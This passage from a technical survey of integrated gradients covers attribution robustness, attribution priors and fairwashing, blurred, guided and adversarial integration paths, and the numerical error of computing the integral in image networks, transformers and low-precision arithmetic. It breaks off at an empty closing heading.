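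*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares how sensitive attributions are to such attacks under several training strategies on CIFAR-10. On one network, a form of regularisation lowered the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.27 to 0.15. It lowered the sensitivity of integrated gradients only from 0.15 to 0.13, a difference well within the spread of the results. Adversarial training worked better on these small images than on larger ones. The paper also finds that greater robustness often comes with lower accuracy or longer training.

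Chen and colleagues point out that stable attributions are not necessarily correct. For example, a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

### Better predictions without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found little evidence in medical images that correcting a network's attributions improves its predictions, or that the two improve together. They had set out to confirm this link, which would be expected if the network generalised badly because it relied on the wrong parts of the image.

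They built two sets of chest X-rays, each with a misleading clue. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the clue was the source of the image. In training, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test 90 per cent came from the other. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the clue was the direction of the X-ray. Each image had a mask showing the region that the network should use, and they tried five ways of making it do so. Two of these, the penalty of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change this causes in the signals inside the network. The adversarial version has a similar aim but uses a second network to detect the change.

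The overlap in the table measures how closely the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest match the mask. It is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they share no pixels.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Only on images shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
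| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from well below chance to 0.68, but the overlap fell. When Viviano and colleagues removed the misleading clue from the heart data, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Accuracy and overlap did rise together on artificial images with a clue in one corner.

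A likely reason for the difference is that a clue in real images may not be confined to one area. If two hospitals use different exposure settings, every pixel carries the clue, including those inside the mask, so no penalty on the rest of the image can stop the model from using it. Viviano and colleagues now doubt whether attribution maps can show that a model has learned a misleading clue.

The study is a limited test of integrated gradients. It used them only to measure the overlap, and none of the five methods penalised them. The mask for the heart task was a circle that left out the edges of the image, so a high overlap does not mean that the network relied on the heart. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used only medical images, with small samples and strong clues.

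### The same decisions with different attributions

A developer can use the same kind of penalty to hide what a model does. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained well-known image classifiers with a penalty designed to change their attribution maps radically without hurting accuracy. The method worked on gradient maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions of an image. The change carried over to images not used in this training and to other attribution methods.

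A penalty on a feature's integrated gradients attribution can reduce it to zero without changing any of the model's scores on the data. Suppose a bank's data contain two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if an applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district. In the data, everyone in the group lives in that district and nobody else does, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models F = x₁ and F = x₂ therefore give every applicant the same score. But for an applicant with (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Both models fit the data equally well, so even a tiny penalty on the attribution of x₁ is enough for training to produce the second, and the bank can then show that ethnicity has an attribution of zero.

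Neither attribution is wrong, because the two models are different functions. They give different outputs for applicants with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, who don't occur in the data. Every axiom holds for both models. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* likewise points out that integrated gradients satisfies its axioms on the paper's own networks as on any other model. Liu and Avci's classifier could have a similar problem if other words in the comments reveal the group, and their short templates would be unlikely to detect it.

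*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that nobody should use common explanation methods as proof that an algorithm decides fairly. It proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that points in directions in which real data vary. In the bank's data, x₁ and x₂ always change together, so the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (1/2, 1/2), and the two models look the same. For large photographs, however, finding these directions is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

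An attribution can therefore be a useful training target, but after a model has been trained to optimise it, it is no longer independent evidence about that model. The convincing successes of attribution priors come from tests that do not involve attributions, such as digits with squares of random shade or predictions for new patients. The bank's model would fail such a test, because comparing the two ethnic groups' scores shows that the penalty changed nothing.

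## Blurred, guided and adversarial paths, 2020 to 2021

Attribution maps from integrated gradients often look speckled. In the map for a photograph of a house finch, for example, pixels all over the background have high attributions. Some researchers blamed the baseline and averaged the attributions over several baselines. From 2020, others tried different paths because they thought the straight-line path caused the problem.

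Researchers had two complaints about the straight-line path. It passes through images that don't look like real photographs, and it crosses regions where the output is very sensitive to pixels that seem irrelevant. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues documented this sensitivity in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021). On the line for one photograph, the score hardly changed after the first 30 per cent, but the partial derivatives stayed large. This is possible because large positive and negative contributions cancel out in the sum. If part of a score is 10(x₁ − x₂) and both pixels brighten together from 0 to 1, that part stays at 0, but the pixels get attributions of 10 and −10. A single pixel's contributions could also cancel out along the line, but the team found that gradients at different points tend to be similar, so the contributions often add up instead.

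### Removing blur step by step

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced the straight line with a series of blurred images. A Gaussian blur turns each pixel into a weighted average of the pixels around it, in which a pixel at distance d has a weight proportional to e^(−d²/α). A larger α means a stronger blur. Let L(α) be the photograph at blur α, so that L(0) is the original, and let Lᵢ(α) be the brightness of pixel i. Their method, Blur IG, gives pixel i the attribution

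BlurIGᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ at L(α)) · (dLᵢ/dα) dα, with α falling from ∞ to 0.

This is the general formula for a path method, with α in place of t. In practice, α starts at a finite maximum. (The sum that Xu and colleagues print for computing the integral has the wrong sign, because it runs in the direction of increasing blur.)

Along the Blur IG path, large shapes appear first and fine details last. This differs from a straight line that starts at a blurred baseline, where each intermediate image is a mixture of the blurred and sharp photographs, so fine details are faintly visible from the start.

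The method of Xu and colleagues uses the most blurred version of the photograph as its baseline, although they say it needs none. The user doesn't have to supply this baseline, but still has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to leave no information.

The argument for blurring comes from scale-space theory, which studies an image at all levels of blur. Xu and colleagues wanted a path that only removes information, because if an altered image contains something new, the score may change for that reason. Scale-space theory expresses this as an axiom called causality: as the blur increases, a local maximum of brightness must not get brighter and a local minimum must not get darker. Gaussian blur satisfies the axiom because it spreads brightness the way diffusion spreads heat:

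∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L.

Here ∇²L, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of the brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is never positive at a peak or negative at a pit, so peaks get darker and pits get brighter. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only blur that has this property and also treats all directions alike, changes continuously with α, and makes two successive blurs equivalent to one stronger blur.

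Fading to black violates the axiom because a pit of brightness 0.4 darkens to 0.2 when the image is at half brightness. Fading to black creates no new peaks or pits, but fading to random noise creates many. Xu and colleagues blame these new peaks and pits for a map of a starfish in which integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted areas outside the animal.

Causality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because blurring can still create new peaks. For example, a narrow ridge may connect a dim patch to a brighter one, with brightness rising steadily along it, so that the dim patch has no peak of its own. Blurring flattens the ridge first, which can leave the dim patch as a separate peak. The network can also recognise things in a blurred image that are not in the original. On the blurred path for lemons, the most common wrong label just before the correct one was "ping-pong ball".

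Blur IG can also show the scale of the details that contribute to a network's prediction. Each value of α restores details of a particular size, so the attributions over a limited range of α measure the contribution of details in the corresponding range of sizes. Most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" came as the width of the blur, σ, fell from 6 to 3, and most of that for "maltese dog" came as σ fell from 3 to 0. The dogs in these photographs appear as large as the bridges, so a likely explanation is that dog breeds differ in fine details.

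Another example uses a network that recognises sounds from a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. In a violin recording, high frequencies counted towards the label "violin" and low ones against it. The opposite was true of "music", although one might expect the network to recognise music by recognising the violin. Any method that gives attributions to pixels can make the same comparison, because these frequencies are positions in the picture.

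The best evidence for Blur IG comes from a container that a network correctly classified as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while integrated gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which suggests that the network relied on the label.

The differences were small in larger tests. Xu and colleagues measured the AUC, here the probability that a random pixel inside an area that people had marked has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. On 9,684 photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for integrated gradients with a black baseline and 0.729 with black and white baselines. On 141 retinal images, Blur IG had a higher AUC than integrated gradients with a black baseline (0.831 against 0.828) but a lower F1, another measure of overlap (0.293 against 0.307).

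### Moving the least sensitive pixels first

Blur IG uses the same path for every network. Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, lets the path depend on the network and moves each pixel when the output is least sensitive to it. It still needs a baseline, and it works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their input value, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
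3. Move the selected pixels towards their input values. With 200 steps, each step covers 1/200 of the sum of all the brightness differences between baseline and input. If the selected pixels arrive before the step has covered that much, select the next 10 per cent.
4. For each pixel that moved, multiply its change in brightness by its partial derivative and add the result to its attribution.
5. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat until every pixel has its input value.

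For F = x₁x₂ + x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the partial derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 + x₂ and x₁. These equal 1 and 0 at the baseline, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The partial derivative for x₂ stays at 0 during this move because x₁ is still 0, so x₂ gets no attribution. Then x₁ moves, with a partial derivative of 2, and gets an attribution of 2. Integrated gradients gives 3/2 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂, which reflects that x₂ affects the output: resetting x₂ to 0 at the input would lower it from 2 to 1.

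The selection rule approximates a more general goal, which is to find the path with the smallest value of

Σᵢ ∫ |(∂F/∂xᵢ at γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt)| dt.

Kapishnikov and colleagues call this quantity noise. Without the absolute value signs, it would be the sum of the attributions, which by completeness equals F(x) − F(x'). The noise therefore can't be less than the absolute value of F(x) − F(x'), and it reaches that minimum only if no pixel ever moves the output in the opposite direction to the overall change. This definition therefore also counts genuine evidence against a label as noise.

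A path chosen this way can stray far from the straight line, into images even less like the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues place evenly spaced anchor points along the line and run Guided IG separately between consecutive points. With one anchor at (1/2, 1/2), the attributions in the example become (7/4, 1/4). As the number of anchors grows, the attributions approach those of integrated gradients.

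The table shows results for Inception networks. Overlap is again the AUC for areas marked by people, here with a black baseline. The last column gives the area under the softmax information curve, using black and white baselines for the methods that need one.

| Method | Photographs: overlap | Retinal images: overlap | Photographs: information curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 | 0.371 |
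| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 | 0.501 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.516 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.546 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.739 |

With 20 anchors, Guided IG did better than integrated gradients on all three scores. Without anchors, it did worse than an edge detector on retinal images, so the choice of anchors can matter more than the choice between the two methods. On photographs, averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies with SmoothGrad, an older method, raised the overlap to 0.773, more than Guided IG did. On retinal images, the same averaging lowered the overlap to 0.637.

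### From the photograph to other classes

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, replaced both the straight line and the baseline. Their path starts at the photograph and leads to an adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network assigns to a wrong class. They reason that recognising a koala amounts to distinguishing it from everything else. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. If pₜ is the probability of the true class t, then

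∇pₜ = −Σᵢ ∇pᵢ, where the sum runs over all the wrong classes i.

For one wrong class i, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of pᵢ and pₜ at the current image.
2. Plan a change of +0.05 for every pixel that raises pᵢ when it brightens, and −0.05 for every pixel that lowers it.
3. Multiply each pixel's planned change by its partial derivative of pₜ, and subtract the result from its attribution. Subtracting reverses the direction, so that the integral runs from the altered image to the photograph.
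4. Make the changes, and repeat until the network assigns the image to class i or a maximum number of steps is reached, such as 20.

Pan and colleagues do this for 20 wrong classes, chosen at random from the 999 in ImageNet, and add up the results. The altered images at the ends of the 20 paths replace the baseline. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses the same idea and argues that it removes the ambiguity of choosing a baseline, because the model determines its adversarial examples. The user must still choose the wrong classes, the step size and the maximum number of steps.

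With the new starting points, the attributions explain why the network identifies a koala rather than, say, a polecat, instead of why it identifies a koala rather than nothing. In one photograph, only the koala stood out when the wrong class was "toilet tissue", but part of the tree trunk also stood out when it was "polecat". Pan and colleagues suggest this is because polecats do not live in trees.

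Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount in each step, however dark it is. The method can therefore attribute importance to black pixels, and it highlighted the shaded body of an elephant that integrated gradients with a black baseline had missed. In a network with only two classes, however, no pixel can count against the label, because the gradients of pᵢ and pₜ are exact opposites and each step adds 0.05 times the absolute value of ∂pₜ/∂xⱼ to the attribution of pixel j.

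Pan and colleagues justify the curved path by claiming that it corresponds to a straight line in the space of the last hidden layer's activations, but this does not follow. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those activations with respect to the pixels, and w the weights that map the activations to the score for class i. A small step along the pixel gradient, Jᵀw, changes the activations in the direction JJᵀw, which generally differs from the direction of w.

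They compared insertion and deletion scores on 1,000 photographs.

| Method | Insertion, Inception v3 | Insertion, ResNet-152 | Deletion, Inception v3 | Deletion, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.407 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Adversarial, 1 wrong class | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Adversarial, 20 wrong classes | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

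Adversarial gradient integration had the best insertion scores (higher is better) and the worst deletion scores (lower is better). Pan and colleagues discount the deletion scores because values that low are not very informative. On Inception v3, the plain gradient scored nearly as well on insertion, so most of the method's advantage over integrated gradients on that model did not require a new path.

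### Which axioms survive

| Axiom | Blur IG | Guided IG | Adversarial gradient integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes, against the most blurred image | yes | for each wrong class separately |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | only if all outputs are the same |
| Linearity | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry preservation | no | yes | only if the wrong classes' scores are symmetric too |
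| Non-decreasing positivity | not guaranteed | yes | not guaranteed |

Blur IG fails symmetry preservation because neighbouring pixels affect the path. Suppose a model multiplies the values of two equally bright pixels, so that both play the same role, but one lies in a large bright area and the other is isolated. As the blur recedes, the pixel in the bright area regains its brightness earlier, so the isolated pixel gets more credit. Xu and colleagues accept this, arguing that the axiom makes sense only for inputs without a spatial layout. Non-decreasing positivity is not guaranteed either, because a pixel can brighten and then darken again along the path.

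Affine scale invariance holds for Blur IG and Guided IG only if all pixels change units together. Rescaling one pixel would change the averages in a blurred image and which partial derivative is smallest. This matters little for photographs but would matter for a table with columns for age and income.

With adversarial gradient integration, the attributions for each wrong class add up to roughly the fall in pₜ along the path to that class. If pₜ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on each of 20 paths, the combined attributions add up to about 16, although no probability exceeds 1. Dividing them by 20 would make them add up to the average fall in pₜ, about 0.8.

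### When the path depends on the model

Linearity holds for a fixed path because the integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ + ∂G/∂xᵢ along the path splits into an integral for F and an integral for G. If the path depends on the model, then F, G and F + G can each have a different path, and the integral for F + G no longer splits into the other two. For Guided IG without anchors, the example from above shows this once we add G = x₂:

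| Model | Partial derivatives at (0, 0) | Path to (1, 1) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁x₂ + x₁ | (1, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | (2, 0) |
| G = x₂ | (0, 1) | x₁ first, then x₂ | (0, 1) |
| F + G | (1, 1) | both together | (3/2, 3/2) |

Linearity would require (2, 1) for F + G. Kapishnikov and colleagues left additivity for further study, and this example shows that it fails.

Friedman's theorem therefore does not cover Guided IG, because the averages it describes use the same paths for every model.

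Adding G also changed the attribution of x₁ from 2 to 3/2, although G does not depend on x₁. Linearity and dummy together prevent this. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for differentiable models, a method with both properties computes a feature's attribution only from that feature's partial derivative. Here, the partial derivative for x₁ is 1 + x₂ with or without G.

A small change in the model can also change Guided IG's attributions a lot. If we add 0.9x₂ to F instead of x₂, x₂ moves first and the attributions are (2, 0.9). If we add 1.1x₂, x₁ moves first and the attributions are (1, 2.1). Integrated gradients gives (1.5, 1.4) and (1.5, 1.6) for the same two models.

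Guided IG's lack of linearity may not matter to someone explaining a single score from a single network. Kapishnikov and colleagues make a similar point about symmetry, noting that in practice one always explains a given function. Linearity matters more when scores are combined. To find out why a network prefers "dog" to "cat", a user of integrated gradients can subtract the "cat" map from the "dog" map. With Guided IG, the difference between the two maps generally isn't the map for the difference in scores.

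### Are cleaner maps better explanations?

Kapishnikov and colleagues think the path should adapt to the model because it then avoids regions with irregular gradients and produces maps that fit the object better. This would be a good reason if the specks were errors, but some may not be. In the model 10(x₁ − x₂), the attributions 10 and −10 are correct, and every path between the same two points gives them. Guided IG can remove only attributions that depend on the path, which come from interactions between pixels. Even then, x₁x₂ + x₁ shows that it can remove credit that a pixel should receive.

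The path itself also affects the map. Blur IG multiplies each gradient by ¼∇²L, the output of an edge detector that does not depend on the network. This factor can make objects recognisable in the map of any network, much as the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ kept a bird visible when researchers scrambled a network's weights. Xu and colleagues note that Blur IG is biased towards shape and integrated gradients towards colour.

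"Attribution in Scale and Space" presents a retinal image as evidence in favour of Blur IG. Integrated gradients with a noise baseline highlighted a bright spot that came from the camera, while Blur IG ignored it. But networks sometimes rely on such artifacts, so one would have to remove the spot and check whether the score changes to know which map was right.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also tried a test that needs no human judgement. They defined the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. For paths that return to their starting point, this average is zero, because every loop cancels out with its reverse. They then added up attributions around 10,000 random loops. On an Inception network, the mean squared error of Guided IG was about a quarter of that of integrated gradients. However, the test favours methods that tend to give smaller attributions, and Guided IG selects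 its path to make them small.

The improvement on the information curve, from 0.499 to 0.546, is better evidence because it depends on the network's own output. But Grad-CAM scored 0.739 with much coarser maps, so the score may partly reflect how compact the highlighted areas are. Guided IG's intermediate images are not natural photographs either, since they show the least important pixels at full brightness while the others are still black. A stronger test would use a network already known to rely on specific evidence, such as the digit network that relied on a patch in the corner. A path that produced a clean picture of the digit but left out the patch would clearly be wrong.

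## Numerical error and the completeness gap

The axioms apply to attributions computed from an exact integral. For most networks that integral has no known formula, so software approximates it by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points on the path and adding up the results. Some of the specks that researchers blamed on the straight-line path may therefore come from using too few points.

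### How many gradients are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues took the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps. They recommended 20 to 300 steps, which usually brought the error within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for the translation network because it is highly nonlinear. They also advised developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately F(x) − F(x'), and to use more steps if they don't. The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x').

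The error shrinks as the number of steps grows, as in the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose exact attribution from 0 to 2 is 1. With 4 steps, the program evaluates the slope at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The slope is 1 at 0.5 and 0 at 1.5 and 2. At the kink, x = 1, it is also 0 if the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0. The average slope is then 1/4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 0.5. The result is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100.

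With one or two steps the result is 0, so the computed attribution violates sensitivity, as the plain gradient does. Only sensitivity and completeness need the number of steps m to go to infinity, though *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) also describes implementation invariance as holding in that limit. Away from kinks, implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and symmetry preservation hold for any number of steps, because they hold for the gradient at each point on the line.

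### Kinks and better rules

There are several alternatives to taking the gradient at the end of each step. The midpoint rule takes it in the middle. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at both ends, which requires one extra gradient in total. Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, chosen so that m points give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1.

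The table compares them with 4 steps, or 4 points for Gauss-Legendre. The exact attribution is 1 in every column.

| Rule | x³, from 0 to 1 | f, from 0 to 2 | f, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 1.406 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Midpoint | 0.984 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Trapezoid | 1.031 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

For a smooth function such as x³, doubling the number of steps eventually halves the error of the first rule but cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules to a quarter. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) observed the same halving in the completeness gap for a variant of the method that follows causal relations between features. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that the midpoint rule needs no more gradients than the first rule.

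The gradient jumps at a kink in F, and the better rules lose their advantage. With any evenly spaced rule, the step containing the jump can add an error of up to about the jump size times the step length, so the error generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. The midpoint rule is exact for the input 2 only because the kink falls on the boundary between two steps. For the input 3, Gauss-Legendre gives the worst result because its second point, which has almost a third of the total weight, lies just before the kink.

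Splitting the line at the kinks can restore the accuracy. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) does this before applying Gauss-Legendre, though for a different problem. For attributions, Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine (2019) computes the integral exactly for piecewise-linear networks, where the gradient is constant between kinks. But for large models it needs about 14,000 gradients per image, according to Swain and Singhi's *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024). It also can't handle the attention and normalisation layers of newer networks.

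*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most recent architectures use smooth units instead of ReLU. The faster rules could help with these architectures, but a smooth unit can still bend sharply. For a one-layer softplus network, *Explaining Explanations* bounds the number of points needed to extend integrated gradients to pairs of features, and this bound grows with the square of the bend's sharpness.

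*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the network so that a short sum is exact. The model is a graph network, which treats objects such as molecules as points joined by links. It uses z + θz², with a learned θ, in place of each ReLU. Each layer of these units at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so four layers give a degree of at most 16. The gradient along the line then has degree at most 15, so 8 Gauss-Legendre points suffice. The measured gap fell to the level of rounding error at exactly 8 points. Accuracy dropped by less than 1 percentage point on four datasets and rose on the fifth, although on one dataset training took eight times as many passes through the data. The guarantee covers scores before they are converted to probabilities, because that conversion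 is not a polynomial.

### Errors that cancel out

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the attributions are accurate. For F(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) − f(x₂), with the same f as before, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2), the exact attributions are (1, −1). Approximating the integral with four steps, and taking the gradient at the end of each, gives (0.5, −0.5). Each attribution is off by 0.5, but they still add up to 0, which equals F(x) − F(x').

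Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap equals the numerical error, but their result concerns the integral of the sum of all the features' contributions. In this example the contributions cancel at every point of the line, so any integration rule gets the integral of their sum right. Swain and Singhi describe the gap as a lower bound on the true error, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in the sum. The 5 per cent tolerance also has no meaning here, because it is a percentage of a total that is zero.

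A user can detect such errors by increasing the number of steps and comparing the individual attributions. With 8 steps the attributions become (0.75, −0.75), so 4 steps were too few, although the gap was zero both times. This check can also fail, so it is best used together with the gap. For f at the input 3, the first rule gives 0.75 with both 4 and 8 steps, but the gap of 0.25 shows the error.

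*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures the completeness gap for an extension of integrated gradients that attributes the output to routes through a network's units. The gap was below 1 per cent of the output difference at the smallest number of steps tested. The paper also compared each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the typical error was at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution, and the lists of highest-ranked routes overlapped by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

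### The stretch where the output has levelled off

Some unexpected features of an attribution map remain however many steps one uses. People often explain integrated gradients as collecting the gradients from the part of the line where the output rises. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs with 200 steps each. They split the line where the score first completed 90 per cent of its total rise and computed the attributions from each part separately.

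| Network | Average position of the split | Absolute attributions, after split ÷ before | Similarity of full map to part before | Similarity of full map to part after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the attributions from the second part add up to only 10 per cent of the rise, but their absolute values are about twice as large as those from the first part. Positive and negative attributions therefore largely cancel, as Kapishnikov and colleagues documented for a single photograph. The gradients are smaller after the split than during the steep rise, but on Inception v3 the second part covers almost three quarters of the line. As a result, the finished map resembles the attributions from the second part, where the output hardly changed.

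Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the part before the split. In a test that removed pixels from the top and the bottom of the ranking and compared the effects, this truncated integral scored 0.284 on Inception v3, compared with 0.249 for the full integral and 0.157 for the part after the split alone (higher is better). The truncated integral was also slightly less sensitive to small changes in the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also treats gradients from the flat stretch as low quality.

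The truncated integral, however, is exactly the integrated gradients for the image at the split point, so it explains that image's score rather than the photograph's. On Inception v3, the split point is on average only 28 per cent of the way from the baseline to the photograph. A feature that starts to affect the score only at full contrast gets no attribution. Truncation also breaks linearity, because each model has its own split point.

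The choice between explaining a score and explaining a probability also matters. If the network converts its scores into probabilities, the gradient of a label's score is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the label's probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so using the probability can reduce the flat stretch's contribution. Miglani and colleagues caution that this does not always happen, for example when p levels off at a lower value.

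### Choosing where to sample

Equal steps waste gradient evaluations on parts of the line where the gradient barely changes. Using the gradient at the start of a step of length h for the whole step gives an error of about ½|g′|h², where g is the gradient of one feature along the line and g′ is its rate of change. Swain and Singhi estimated the average size of g′ from 200 photographs, with 128 points each, and then searched for the points that minimise the sum of these errors. They used the same points for all other photographs because the curves for individual images looked similar.

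For example, suppose g′ is 16 on the first fifth of the line and 1 on the rest. With 20 equal steps, 4 of them fall in the first fifth, and the estimated error is 0.10. Placing 10 steps in each part lowers it to 0.064.

On Inception v3, the gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the photograph, where the image becomes visible to the network. On Blur IG's path, they changed fastest near the end. The table shows the average completeness gap as a percentage of the difference in output.

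| Method and points | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, equal steps | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Integrated gradients, chosen points | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, equal steps | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG, chosen points | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided IG, equal steps | 78.6% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
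| Guided IG, chosen points | 66.6% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 61.0% |

Choosing the points helped Blur IG most. For integrated gradients, the benefit disappeared at 128 points, where the average gap was still above 5 per cent. The smallest number of points recommended in 2017 would have been far too few for this network.

Guided IG satisfies completeness in theory, but the sum of its computed attributions missed the required total by about 61 per cent even with 128 sampled points. Its path depends on the gradients at those points, so changing the number of points changes the path itself. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) reports that Guided IG's maps also looked starkly different when computed on a GPU and on a CPU.

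### Transformers and language models

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, computed integrated gradients with 50 steps on seven vision transformers, image networks that use the same attention layers as language models. The completeness gap averaged 6.2 in units of the score, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input, which isn't designed to satisfy completeness.

This numerical error has been traced to layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling all the numbers hardly changes the result, so on a line from an all-zero baseline, almost all the change in output happens right next to the baseline.

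For a number one standard deviation above the mean, with σ² = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the normalised value at position t is t/√(t² + ε). This value has already reached 0.988 at t = 0.02, the first of 50 evaluation points, so the computed attributions add up to about 0.03 instead of 1. Mehri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, this sum approaches zero as ε does. Their proof covers a normalisation layer on its own; in a complete network, constants added before the layer can keep its input away from zero, which makes the rise less abrupt.

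To fix this, they treat the divisor as a constant when computing gradients and make similar changes to other layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that another set of modified gradients satisfies completeness in language models without integration. One of the changes is to halve the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied. These methods save a lot of computation, but they don't use the gradients of the function itself, so the usual proof of implementation invariance does not apply.

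Researchers who still compute the integral use many steps on language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models but 1,000 for a Qwen model, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) averaged over 128 baselines. It used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

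### Low-precision arithmetic

Increasing the number of steps doesn't help if the gradients are wrong. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so a program that adds up 300 gradients of 1 gets stuck at 256. Keeping the running total in 32-bit numbers avoids this particular error.

Errors inside the network are harder to avoid. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared 16-bit and 32-bit gradients in two Gemma-4 models. For long prompts, the 16-bit and 32-bit gradients had almost unrelated directions in the lower third of the layers. Short text prompts and a Qwen model were affected far less. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, noise of 0.0001 substantially changed most of the gradients on prompts with images. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) examined a model in which two of 24 layers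 produced faulty gradients. Recomputing only those layers' attention gradients in 32-bit arithmetic made the model's gradient more than 100 times smaller, although the outputs were identical to the last bit.

Both papers studied gradients with respect to weights, which are used in training, and neither tested integrated gradients. But gradients with respect to the input pass back through the same layers, so they could contain the same errors. The model's outputs can be correct despite these errors, but a completeness gap that stays large as the number of steps grows might reveal them.

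### What to check

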